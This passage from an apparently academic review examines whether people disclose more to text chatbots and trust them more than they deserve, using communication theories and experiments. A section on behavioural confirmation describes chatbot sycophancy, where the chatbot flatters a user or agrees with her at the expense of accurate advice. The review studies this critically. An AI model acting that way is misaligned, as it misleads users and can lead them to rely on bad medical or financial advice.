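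Presence may also have a drawback that the theory does not account for. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a workshop paper on conversational interfaces, connects several findings by suggesting that people may feel more judged by a system with more presence, such as one with a human-like face. Cox acknowledges that studies conflict on how presence affects disclosure, as we would expect if warmth encourages disclosure and fear of judgement discourages it.

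The missing-context hypothesis applies more easily to chatbots. It attributes careless disclosure to losing sight of the audience, and a conversation with a chatbot has no boss, relative or other human listener. The hypothesis should therefore predict even less restraint than in text conversations between people. Its other prediction, that uninhibited people resist influence, is harder to apply because it came from research on groups arguing towards a decision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice has invited its influence.

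A text chatbot does well on three of Daft and Lengel's four criteria for media richness. It replies at once, addresses one particular person and uses ordinary language, but it carries few cues. By media richness theory, then, a chatbot ought to suit fairly ambiguous personal matters, though the theory makes no prediction about disclosure or trust.

### The hyperpersonal model with one human in it

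All four parts of the hyperpersonal model assume two people, so each part needs separate treatment when a chatbot replaces one of them.

The hyperpersonal model's account of the receiver transfers well to chatbots. A user knows little about what produced a chatbot's reply and can fill the gaps with favourable assumptions. Idealisation depends on a good first impression, which fluent, courteous, correctly spelled prose provides. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, describes how developers fine-tune models (train them further for a purpose) to use polite, empathetic and validating language, which leads users to see the chatbot as a supportive confidant or a medical expert. Between people, spelling and tone are at least some evidence of the writer's care or education. A language model writes equally well when its advice is bad, so a reader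 who judges it by its prose will tend to trust it too much.

Idealisation through a shared group, the older route, works less well with a general-purpose assistant because it isn't a fellow debtor or patient. Designers can try to create a shared group by giving the chatbot a persona that matches the user's current concern. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) compares a chatbot that has such a persona with one that has no persona and one that makes generic disclosures.

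The sender component of the hyperpersonal model has to cover both the chatbot and the user. Selective self-presentation loses its usual meaning for the chatbot, because a language model has no offline self to conceal. Its attractive manner comes from training, in which developers adjust the model towards replies that people prefer. A person who hides their temper online may reveal it when they meet a friend face to face. A user never meets a chatbot offline, so their favourable view can last until they notice it make a mistake. This suggests that trust in a chatbot could be more durable than trust in an online friend, but could also end abruptly.

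The sender's part of the hyperpersonal model, which here describes the user, fits chatbots worst. Walther's senders choose what to reveal because they want to be liked. Users who don't care about impressing a chatbot lack this motive, so this part of the model gives no reason to expect them to disclose more than they would in person. If they do care, it predicts that they will select and phrase what they disclose to make themselves look good. It doesn't predict a candid admission of something shameful in either case. Candour follows more naturally from lost restraint, which belongs to the missing-context hypothesis, or from the absence of anyone who might judge.

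The channel favours the user more than any form of text between people does. People using email have to wait for an answer, and people in a live chat keep the other person waiting while they write. A chatbot user can spend forty minutes on a sentence without keeping anybody waiting, and then get a reply in seconds. The speed of that reply carries little social meaning, since it doesn't indicate eagerness or free time. People may still read meaning into it. Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which users were more satisfied when a chatbot took longer to reply.

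Behavioural confirmation, the feedback part of the hyperpersonal model, is more literal with a chatbot because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. If a user writes that the chatbot understands her better than her husband does, its next reply is based partly on that sentence. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, makes that reply more likely to confirm what she wrote. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should study sycophancy as a form of communication, not only as a technical flaw, and connect it to work on flattery between people.

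A human partner eventually gets tired, disagrees or wants to talk about their own troubles. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, which applies research on close relationships to chatbots, argues that they can respond in ways people find supportive but make only superficial requests of their users. Some of the limits on feedback between people are therefore missing with a chatbot. On this reasoning, the hyperpersonal model predicts fairly definitely that trust should start high and rise. Its prediction about disclosure depends on whether users want to make a good impression on a machine.

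### Do people apply social rules to machines?

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers. This claim, known as "computers are social actors", rests on the idea of a social script, a remembered sequence of behaviour for a familiar encounter, such as ordering a beer. When a computer gives enough social cues, people follow the script for dealing with a person, "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer".

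Experiments in the 1990s supported the claim with very simple machines. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) list several of them in *Building a Stronger CASA*. Participants rated a computer more favourably if the researchers had called it their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They also evaluated a computer more positively when that computer asked for the evaluation than when they gave it on paper, just as people tend to be kinder when they evaluate someone face to face.

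The claim applies only if the machine gives off enough social cues and people can treat it as a source of messages rather than a channel for someone else's. Gambino and colleagues note that gluing googly eyes to a stapler is not enough. No one has specified how many cues are enough, but a chatbot that writes its own replies to whatever a user types meets both conditions better than the desktop programs of the 1990s, which displayed prewritten responses.

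If the claim is right, it supplies the assumption the older theories need. People who treat a chatbot as a social partner should try to look good in front of it, respond to its disclosures with their own, and warm to its compliments. Xu and Liao recommend using the hyperpersonal model to explain how people form impressions of a chatbot from its messages, and the work of Nass and colleagues to explain why they form impressions of a machine at all.

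Nass and his colleagues held that people respond socially to computers even though they know they are typing to a machine. Nass and Moon rejected both anthropomorphism and deliberate social behaviour as explanations. Another possible explanation is that people are addressing whoever wrote the software. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving all participants the same interaction and telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would be surprising if everyone had a programmer in mind.

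People can also know they are talking to a chatbot and still respond to it socially for a long time. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found people who had formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots have "real" human qualities. So the objection fails as a refutation. Knowledge can still make a difference, though, since the word "chatbot" lowered social presence in the experiment by Hendriks and colleagues.

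Failed replications are a more serious problem. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, studied how people answer when a computer interviews them. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, tested the related idea that people distort their answers to a machine to look better, and their data did not support it. This matters for the sender's part of the hyperpersonal model, because people who don't distort their answers for a machine presumably aren't trying to impress it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated an early experiment and concluded that the theory no longer holds for the kind of machine on which Nass and his colleagues first tested it.

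Gambino and colleagues propose a revision that could explain such failures. They argue that people have learned separate scripts for machines through decades of practice, and follow them as mindlessly as the scripts they use with other people. In one study they cite, children responded less socially to robots over time as they became disappointed with them. In another, people did not trust a smartphone agent at first but came to trust it over two months. In a third, people who followed the same script with a robot or a human partner said the robot made them feel connected and described the human as impersonal. The last result fits neither the original claim nor the idea that machines are weak substitutes for people.

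The revision is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Gambino and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out what scripts for machines contain. Until they do, almost any behaviour towards a chatbot could count as following a human script or a machine script, and a null result could mean only that participants were paying attention. The revision becomes useful once somebody specifies a script in advance. One candidate is the habit, learned from search engines and medical questionnaires, of entering embarrassing facts plainly because the answer depends on them. A user who brought that habit to a chatbot would be candid about private matters without feeling close to it, and might trust the answer only as far as it looked competent.

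### An early study of trust

Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt applied both families of theory to customer-service chatbots in *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma* (2021). The dilemma is that a firm may have to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot, although doing so puts them off. The researchers compared a chatbot that did not reveal what it was with one that did, and with versions that also gave selected information about either the chatbot's expertise or its weaknesses. Revealing only that it was a chatbot reduced trust, but adding either kind of information softened the effect.

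The first result fits social presence theory, since users who see the label no longer think they are talking to a person. The second can be explained with the hyperpersonal model, except that the firm, not the chatbot, does the selective self-presentation. Information about weaknesses also helped, which suggests that flattering claims weren't necessary and that customers may simply have wanted to know what to expect. *Trust me, I'm a bot*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared service settings. When the matter was critical to customers, the label reduced their trust, which made them less willing to stay. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, the label made customers more willing to stay, perhaps because they expected less of a machine.

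These studies support the limited conclusion that the partner's stated identity can change trust while the channel stays the same. They concern shopping and service, where customers have little to disclose and might reasonably have expected a human employee. Someone who opens an app called an AI assistant doesn't expect a human, so a label has no mistaken expectation to correct.

### Drinking before work

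Suppose a warehouse worker tells a text-only assistant that she has been drinking before work and asks what she should do. The assistant keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

If social presence theory is right, her message is somewhat surprising. With few signs that anybody is listening, she would be more likely to ask how long alcohol stays in the blood than to explain why she wants to know. If she did admit to drinking, she would probably leave out the reasons, and impersonal advice would have little influence on her. The prediction is weaker if the assistant replies that her situation sounds hard and asks how long it has been going on. Social information processing theory allows for this, although it predicts that closeness takes many exchanges to develop.

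The missing-context hypothesis predicts that she would write bluntly, because no supervisor is looking at her and nobody's expression changes. She would say that she is drunk by nine most mornings, and she might be just as blunt in dismissing the suggestion that she see a doctor.

The hyperpersonal model predicts that, if she treats the assistant socially, she edits her message before sending it. She changes four drinks to "a couple" and adds that she has never had an accident. The assistant praises her honesty and suggests some sensible steps. She infers from its tone and clear organization that it understands her and knows medicine, a mistake that *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* discusses as the "trust-your-doctor heuristic". She then keeps presenting herself as the responsible employee the reply described. She reveals more with each message and trusts the assistant more, but never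 corrects the number of drinks.

A researcher could tell the blunt account from the polished one only by comparing what she typed with an independent record, such as a drinking diary or a breath test, or by recording her deletions, as Walther did. The difference also matters to her, because advice suited to someone who has a couple of drinks may be dangerous for someone who is physically dependent on alcohol and stops suddenly.

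Speaking with the assistant instead of typing changes both what the user hears and what she can edit. Hearing a voice should increase social presence, and with it trust and disclosure. But if the voice also reminds her that she has an audience, the missing-context hypothesis predicts more restraint. The hyperpersonal model predicts that she will lose some control over her account, because she can't delete a slurred word or a long hesitation. The effect of hearing the assistant is harder to predict. *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions* (Walther, Deandrea and Tong, 2010) examined the idea that people hold on to their expectations of a partner for longer when they can't hear one another. A human voice can correct a flattering impression by revealing boredom or doubt. A synthetic voice expresses only what its designers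 allow, so it may preserve an idealised impression as well as text does, or even improve it.

The next case is a text chatbot with memory. A First Look, an outline of communication theory for students, notes Walther's view that people send more messages that develop the relationship when they think they may meet their partner again. An assistant that will remember the woman gives her a continuing relationship and a reputation to protect. The hyperpersonal model therefore predicts more trust, more disclosure and more polished self-presentation, and she may find "a couple" even harder to correct next week. The missing-context hypothesis instead predicts less disclosure, because a reference to last Tuesday's conversation reminds her that someone or something is keeping track. Cox reports that one user of a chatbot without memory between sessions compared it to "just journaling" and did not feel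 judged.

In the final case, the assistant has no memory, and an on-screen notice identifies it as an AI. Social presence theory predicts less trust and less disclosure. The missing-context hypothesis predicts more disclosure, because the notice rules out a human listener. The strong form of the claim that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers predicts little change, because people are supposed to apply those rules whatever they know about the machine. The notice might also lead the user to assume that a machine will be objective or discreet, a shortcut called the machine heuristic, which could increase her trust. If she already knew that the assistant was an AI, none of the theories predicts that the notice will have much effect.

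The table gives the direction of each prediction. The first row compares the text-only assistant with a person she meets face to face, and the other rows compare the changed assistant with the text-only one. The last column assumes she treats the assistant socially. If she feels there is nobody to impress, the hyperpersonal model still predicts higher trust in the first row but makes no clear prediction about disclosure.

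| Change | Social presence theory | Missing-context hypothesis | Hyperpersonal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only assistant instead of a person face to face | Trust lower, disclosure lower | Trust lower (weak prediction), disclosure higher and blunt | Trust higher, disclosure higher but polished |
| Add voice | Trust higher, disclosure higher | Trust unclear, disclosure lower | Trust unclear, disclosure less polished and probably lower |
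| Add memory | Trust and disclosure higher if memory makes the assistant seem involved | Trust unclear, disclosure lower | Trust higher, disclosure higher and more polished |
| Add an AI label that tells the user something new | Trust lower, disclosure lower | Trust unclear, disclosure higher | Little change if social rules apply mindlessly; otherwise disclosure less polished and trust dependent on what the user assumes about machines |

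## Do people disclose more to a chatbot than to a person?

On average, people disclose about as much to a machine as they do to a person. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled experiments from 2003 to 2024 in which people interacted one-to-one with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. In the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, people disclosed 0.025 standard deviations more to the machine, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so the true average difference could favour either partner but is unlikely to be large. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about eleven times as likely if the partner made no difference as if it made one.

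This result fits neither social presence theory, which predicts that people disclose less to a machine, nor the missing-context hypothesis, which predicts that they disclose more. Zhou and colleagues also found that people rated machines 0.28 standard deviations lower than humans on social presence, and rated them less likeable and less competent. Those ratings may not come from the same studies that measured disclosure, but if disclosure followed presence as closely as social presence theory implies, people should have revealed somewhat less to machines.

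As with text between people, the average could conceal effects in opposite directions. The nine results did not vary significantly more than expected by chance, so Zhou and colleagues did not look for conditions under which people disclose more to one partner or the other. With so few studies, the test could easily have missed a real pattern. The pool also mixes chatbots with robots and animated characters, and in some experiments a hidden person operated the machine. A second meta-analysis, *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), covers what encourages people to disclose to AI rather than whether they would have told a human more. Who the human partner was and what the researchers counted as disclosure help explain why results differ between individual experiments.

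### An interviewer that nobody operates

The idea that people confide in computers predates chatbots that can hold a conversation. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Weisband and Kiesler (who had also worked on the 1984 experiments on missing social cues) found that people revealed more on computerised questionnaires than on traditional ones, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. They suggested that answers seem to disappear into the computer, which gives people an illusion of privacy. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recount this work in *It's Only a Computer*. They wanted to know whether a machine could nod and express sympathy, which a questionnaire cannot do, and still leave people feeling unobserved.

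Researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud, nodded and offered phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Everyone met the same character, but the researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled it and others that a colleague in another room was working it like a puppet and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person operated the character in some interviews and software operated it in the rest.

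People who thought they were talking to a computer-controlled character reported less fear of being judged than those told that a person controlled it (averaging 16.54 against 18.61). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to appear in a good light (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a person or a computer actually controlled the character affected neither score. The paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be fairly large, but its averages and standard errors imply only about half that.

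The lower score for impression management favours the missing-context hypothesis over the hyperpersonal model, in which senders write to be liked. But these scores come from questionnaires and don't measure what anyone revealed. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a journal version of the study reported that people disclosed more honestly and openly when they believed they were speaking only to the computer.

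The conference paper's exclusions are a weakness. The researchers removed 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out which story the participant had heard. They also removed everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about what controlled the character. That left 154 people, so roughly a quarter of the original sample apparently did not believe the story or did not remember it. If nervous or suspicious people were more likely to fail this check after one story than after the other, the two groups no longer matched.

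The human in the comparison was also unusual, because she was a stranger who listened from another room and chose from a set of recorded lines. One participant complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." This participant was objecting to eavesdroppers, and we can infer little from the remark about how they would have spoken to a doctor or a friend. The experiment is good evidence that people relax when they think nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that they would rather confide in a machine than in someone they have chosen to talk to.

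Ordinary text chatbots lack this interviewer's face and voice, which may make people more willing to disclose to them. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which people's concern with looking good increased as they kept interacting with a virtual human but decreased as they kept interacting with a text-based system.

### A person introduced as a chatbot

In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner tested how believing that a partner is a chatbot affects typed conversation. Every participant chatted with a person, but the researchers told some of them it was a chatbot. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they used a person because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to emotional disclosures. Some participants talked about how they felt about a problem, and others about their schedule for the day. Those who talked about their feelings came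 away feeling better, more optimistic, better understood and warmer towards their partner. These gains, and the amount they disclosed, were the same whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot.

*Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the 2018 study had 98 participants, or about 25 in each of the four conditions. Groups of that size are enough to detect a large difference, but not to establish that there is none. A human also wrote the supposed chatbot's replies, which gave it an unrealistic advantage at the time. This matters less now that language models write fluent and sympathetic text. Ho adds that later work by the same group found that in some conversations chatbot partners were more distracting than human ones, and ultimately worse.

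*Digital Confessions* (2024), a larger experiment, came to the same conclusion about disclosure and measured some possible reasons. Its 286 participants interacted with either a human or a chatbot, and this partner showed either little or a lot of empathy. Participants rated their disclosures as equally intimate whichever partner they had. Those with the chatbot feared judgement less, but they also trusted their partner less.

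In the experiment, perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate the disclosures were, but fear and trust did not. The results therefore do not confirm that the two differences cancelled each other out, with less fear encouraging disclosure to the chatbot and less trust discouraging it. A chatbot may well make people less afraid of contempt, but this would do little to increase disclosure if what restrains them is the thought that someone could find out who they are.

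The paper instead explains the equal disclosure by arguing that people apply social rules to computers as they do to humans. This accounts for that result but not for the differences in fear and trust. If participants had treated the chatbot entirely as another person, they should have been as worried about its opinion of them, and as willing to trust it, as they would be with a person.

### The doctor, the screen and the chatbot

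Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, tried to separate the effect of the channel from that of the partner. They asked 373 people to imagine having a mental health consultation. Everyone had the same script, which begins with the patient feeling cut off from friends and family and ends with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined the conversation taking place in person. The other two saw it on a picture of a smartphone, one as a chat with a doctor and the other as a chat with an AI system.

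The researchers looked for what they call machine-mediated disinhibition, a loss of restraint people feel because their partner is a machine and so cannot judge them. They distinguish it from both anonymity and low social presence. In effect, they adapted the missing-context hypothesis by attributing disinhibition to the partner instead of the channel. They measured this disinhibition with six statements, such as one about feeling less constrained in discussing mental health with this doctor or chatbot. They also asked participants three questions about how likely they were to disclose private information.

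| | Doctor in person | Doctor by text | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 98 | 141 | 134 |
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Disinhibition | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| Agreement, from 1 to 7, that they had chatted with a machine | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

Participants were more willing to disclose to the doctor in person than to the doctor by text (p = .031) or the chatbot (p < .001). Willingness did not differ significantly between the doctor by text and the chatbot (p = .150). The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.83, so having a chatbot rather than a doctor on text may have had no effect, or a larger effect than having the doctor on text rather than in person appeared to have. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that patients are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to human providers, whether in person or by text, but their data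 support this only for the doctor in person.

The last row of the table shows that many people who saw Dr Doe's name and a human icon thought they were dealing with a machine. Perhaps the scripted questions read like a chatbot's, or some participants took "machine-based" to include any chat on a phone. Either way, the experiment did not cleanly separate the effect of the channel from that of the partner. Part of the drop from the consulting room to the doctor by text could reflect doubts about whether the doctor was human. The comparison between the doctor by text and the chatbot was partly between people who suspected a machine and people who were surer of it, so it may understate how much a convincing human partner would have mattered.

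Disinhibition did not differ significantly between the groups. The averages were in the same order as those for willingness, with the chatbot lowest, and the two measures were strongly correlated (.88). So there is no sign that the chatbot made people less restrained, and any small effect is more likely to have made them more restrained. The statements may not have measured what the researchers intended, though, because feeling "less constrained" with a doctor implies a comparison with someone else, and participants could choose whom.

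Most importantly, participants in this experiment disclosed nothing and only predicted what they would say about hallucinations that most of them had presumably never had. Alsaad and colleagues attribute the low willingness to confide in the chatbot to its lack of accountability, worries about what happens to the data, and a feeling that its sympathy is not genuine. All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers measured only disinhibition and willingness, so they cannot tell whether any of these factors contributed to participants' reluctance.

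### AI replies under a human name

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, recorded what people wrote. Across two randomised trials, 492 university students answered a series of questions and read a partner's answer to each. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, half from six real students and half from PaLM 2, a Google language model told to answer as six invented students. Participants believed the exchange was live, and the software added short random delays to make it seem so. After the exchange, they chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

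In the first trial, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. Some participants made small talk and others had "deep talk" about topics such as their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship. After deep talk, people felt closer to their partner when the language model had written the answers (4.48 on average) than when real students had (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but the difference was not significant.

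The AI answers apparently worked better because they disclosed more. The researchers measured disclosure as the share of words about oneself, emotions or social life, and the AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 against 32.3 for the students'. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, and their own answers scored slightly higher when the AI had written their partner's (34.8 against 33.3, p = .049). The measure is crude, since "My friend is happy" scores very high and a bare statement that one went bankrupt scores low.

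The real students also had more reason to be careful. They had written their answers in a room with nine others, knowing that one of them would later read what they wrote. The invented students had no secrets to protect and would never meet their readers. Kleinert and colleagues similarly suggest that AI has the advantage because disclosing is risky for people. The result may therefore be due as much to the students' caution as to the AI's skill with words, and a person who set out to make a friend might have done better.

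The second trial tested the effect of the label. It compared the 164 people from the first trial who had done deep talk with 170 new participants who were told that their partner was an AI. Half of the new participants were actually reading the real students' answers. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a student or an AI had written the answers.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the statistics support. The claim requires the AI's lead over the students to be significantly smaller under the AI label than under the human label, and this difference was not significant (p = .155). The results do point in that direction. Under the human label, closeness rose during the conversation by 1.33 points with AI answers and by 1.07 with the students' answers. Under the AI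 label, it rose by 1.02 and 1.03 respectively. The comparison closest to everyday life is between AI answers labelled as AI and human answers labelled as human, where closeness rose by almost the same amount (1.02 and 1.07).

The label also affected how much participants wrote, but the share of disclosing words was practically identical, at 34.1 in both groups. Those who thought their partner was an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who thought it was human, so by this count they revealed around eight per cent less. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to lower motivation, since people who wrote more also felt closer. But people might also write less to a machine because they see no need for politeness or padding, which would fit the idea that they have separate scripts for machines. In that case, shorter answers would not mean that they were holding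 anything back.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross with similar results. Each of 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots about topics such as work, health and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. But their answers to D12 contained stronger emotion, and they did not trust either one significantly more.

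Comparing each participant with themselves helps, but 22 people are very few, and a handful of talkative ones could produce a difference in length. Most participants also suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban takes this to mean that the introduction alone changed how they behaved, even though they did not believe it. They may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The names could have had their own effect, apart from any claim about who was human, since "Sam" is a person's name and "D12" is a serial number.

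### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the researchers who asked about fear of judgement found less of it with a machine. The evidence comes from the virtual interviewer, *Digital Confessions* and marketing research. *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024) reports three experiments in which people were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they worried less about how they came across. The difference was greatest for people who are generally self-conscious and for conversations that involved sensitive information. This is good support for the half of the missing-context hypothesis that says people feel less restraint with a chatbot. It is less certain that this leads them to reveal more, because participants in *Digital Confessions* described their disclosures to the chatbot and to the person as equally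 intimate.

Distrust of chatbots could explain why people often don't disclose more to them than to a person, but the evidence is thinner than the frequent appeals to this explanation suggest. In the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, people said they trusted machines slightly less than humans, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the interval just includes zero. When researchers measured behavior, such as taking a risk that depended on the partner, the difference was 0.02, with strong evidence that there was none. Kleinert and colleagues had participants play a game in which they could entrust money to their partner, but nearly half handed over the maximum, so the game could not measure differences in trust between partners. If distrust reduces disclosure to chatbots, it seems to do so mainly when people are stating an opinion about them.

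Zhou and Li found that chatbots did best with sensitive information, while Alsaad and colleagues asked about something very sensitive and found that the chatbot came last. The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate how embarrassing a disclosure is from how much depends on the response. The warehouse worker who drinks before her shift may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a colleague. But if she needs supervised treatment to stop safely, she has to tell someone who can arrange it, and her embarrassment matters less. The same applies to a person who hears voices. If this explanation is right, chatbots should do best with matters that are shameful but need only listening or advice. It fits the results, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments varied embarrassment independently of how much depended on the response.

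Findings also depend on whether people imagine an encounter or have one. Alsaad and colleagues had people imagine a consultation, whereas Ho, Hancock and Miner had them hold a conversation. In the meta-analysis, people who only imagined an encounter rated machines well below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy, but people who had a real exchange did not rate them significantly lower. Zhou and colleagues could not run the same comparison for disclosure. The method probably matters there too, because people imagining a chatbot have only their general opinion of chatbots to go on, while people talking to one also have its replies. Where stated willingness and behaviour conflict, behaviour deserves more weight. The behavioural results range from equal disclosure to somewhat shorter answers when people believe their partner is a machine.

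These experiments also assigned partners at random, which is the right way to isolate the partner's effect but doesn't reflect how people come to confide in chatbots. Someone who writes to a chatbot about his debts has chosen it over his brother, and perhaps over telling nobody. He may well be one of the self-conscious people for whom Zhou and Li found the largest advantage. Random assignment averages him with others who would rather call a friend. Even if average disclosure is equal, then, some users could be telling a chatbot things they have never told anyone, and only records of real use could show how common such users are.

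## Do text-only assistants win more trust than they deserve?

The man with the hidden debts may tell a chatbot no more than he would tell a person and still follow its advice too readily. Suppose he asks it whether to combine his loans into one. He trusts its competence if he thinks it knows about lending, and its goodwill if he thinks it is on his side. He relies on it if he signs a new loan agreement because of what it wrote. He could do any of these without the others. He might think the chatbot is knowledgeable but suspect that it favours certain lenders, or believe it is on his side and still phone a debt adviser before signing.

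Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, separate cognitive trust, which comes from seeing someone as competent, from affective trust, which is a feeling of safety with them. They worry that a chatbot's friendliness can make fallible information seem trustworthy. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, draw on a similar distinction from research on trust between people, who judge each other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Reliance is easier to study than cognitive or affective trust because researchers can watch what people do.

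### Counting the wrong answers a user accepts

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting wrong answers from an AI. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A user accepts 79 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |

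The user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent, and rejects 1 of the 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 1 per cent. In total, the user accepts 95 of the 100 answers, while the assistant is right on 80, so acceptance exceeds accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Someone who chose 80 answers to accept by drawing lots would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. This person has the same over-reliance rate as the user and accepts answers as often as the assistant is right, but rejects 16 right ones. To tell these two people apart, researchers need to measure discrimination, the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score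 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Given one right and one wrong answer, the user accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one in 79/80 × 4/20, or 0.1975, of pairs. The user accepts both or rejects both in another 0.7925 of pairs, which count half and so add 0.396. The total is 0.59, so the user is only slightly better at spotting mistakes than someone guessing at random, who would score 0.5.

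The over-reliance rate is also based on very few cases when an assistant rarely makes mistakes. If a better model made two mistakes in 100 answers and the user accepted both, the rate would rise to 100 per cent, even though accepted mistakes would have fallen from 16 to two. Whether the user trusts too much in practice depends on the alternatives and the stakes. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth taking if nothing better is available and little is at stake, but not if a phone call would settle the matter and the user could lose their home over a mistake.

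### What people do with planted mistakes

Researchers often plant mistakes in experiments so that they know which answers a careful user should reject. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded 77 people working with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to paste in whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task, and some hesitated over the misinformation but still accepted it. People who relied on it less read the task carefully and copied only the parts they needed.

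Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Kyle Orland, in an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that across their 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. Faulty AI lowered accuracy regardless of the time pressure and incentives Shaw and Nave set. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed thinking less.

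These experiments show that many people accept wrong answers they had some chance of catching, but not that users accept too much from assistants in general. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects fact-checking, also reviews evidence of the opposite failure, in which people hesitate to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than humans. The experiments with planted mistakes also don't show why people accept them.

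### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The hyperpersonal model explains misplaced trust as the result of idealising a partner known only through text. Gulati and Oliver make the related argument that text chat hides faces, gaze and signs of judgement, and that people trust more readily because they feel safer. Their paper presents no new data, so this is a hypothesis.

Another explanation, the machine heuristic, is that users trust the assistant because they know it is a machine. The remaining explanation is that long, fluent and confident answers may convince people regardless of who or what they think wrote them.

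Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each one predicts for trust.

| Change | Idealisation | Machine heuristic | The text itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the same answer as AI instead of human | Lower if readers need to imagine a person, otherwise no change | Higher | No change |
| Make the answer longer and more confident but no more accurate | No clear prediction | No change | Higher |
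| Keep the words but add cues that reveal more about the partner | Lower | Lower if the cues make the partner seem human | Little change |

### Giving a machine a credit card number

In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people look for a plane ticket online with the help of a chat agent, either a human or a machine. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for the participant's credit card details, and participants reported how likely they were to provide them. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and measured their belief in machines with five statements.

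Participants were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human. The difference came from people who already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy. People without that belief were about equally willing to give their details to either agent, and the belief did not affect willingness to give them to the human. The machine heuristic predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain by the quality of the prose or by a general readiness to trust.

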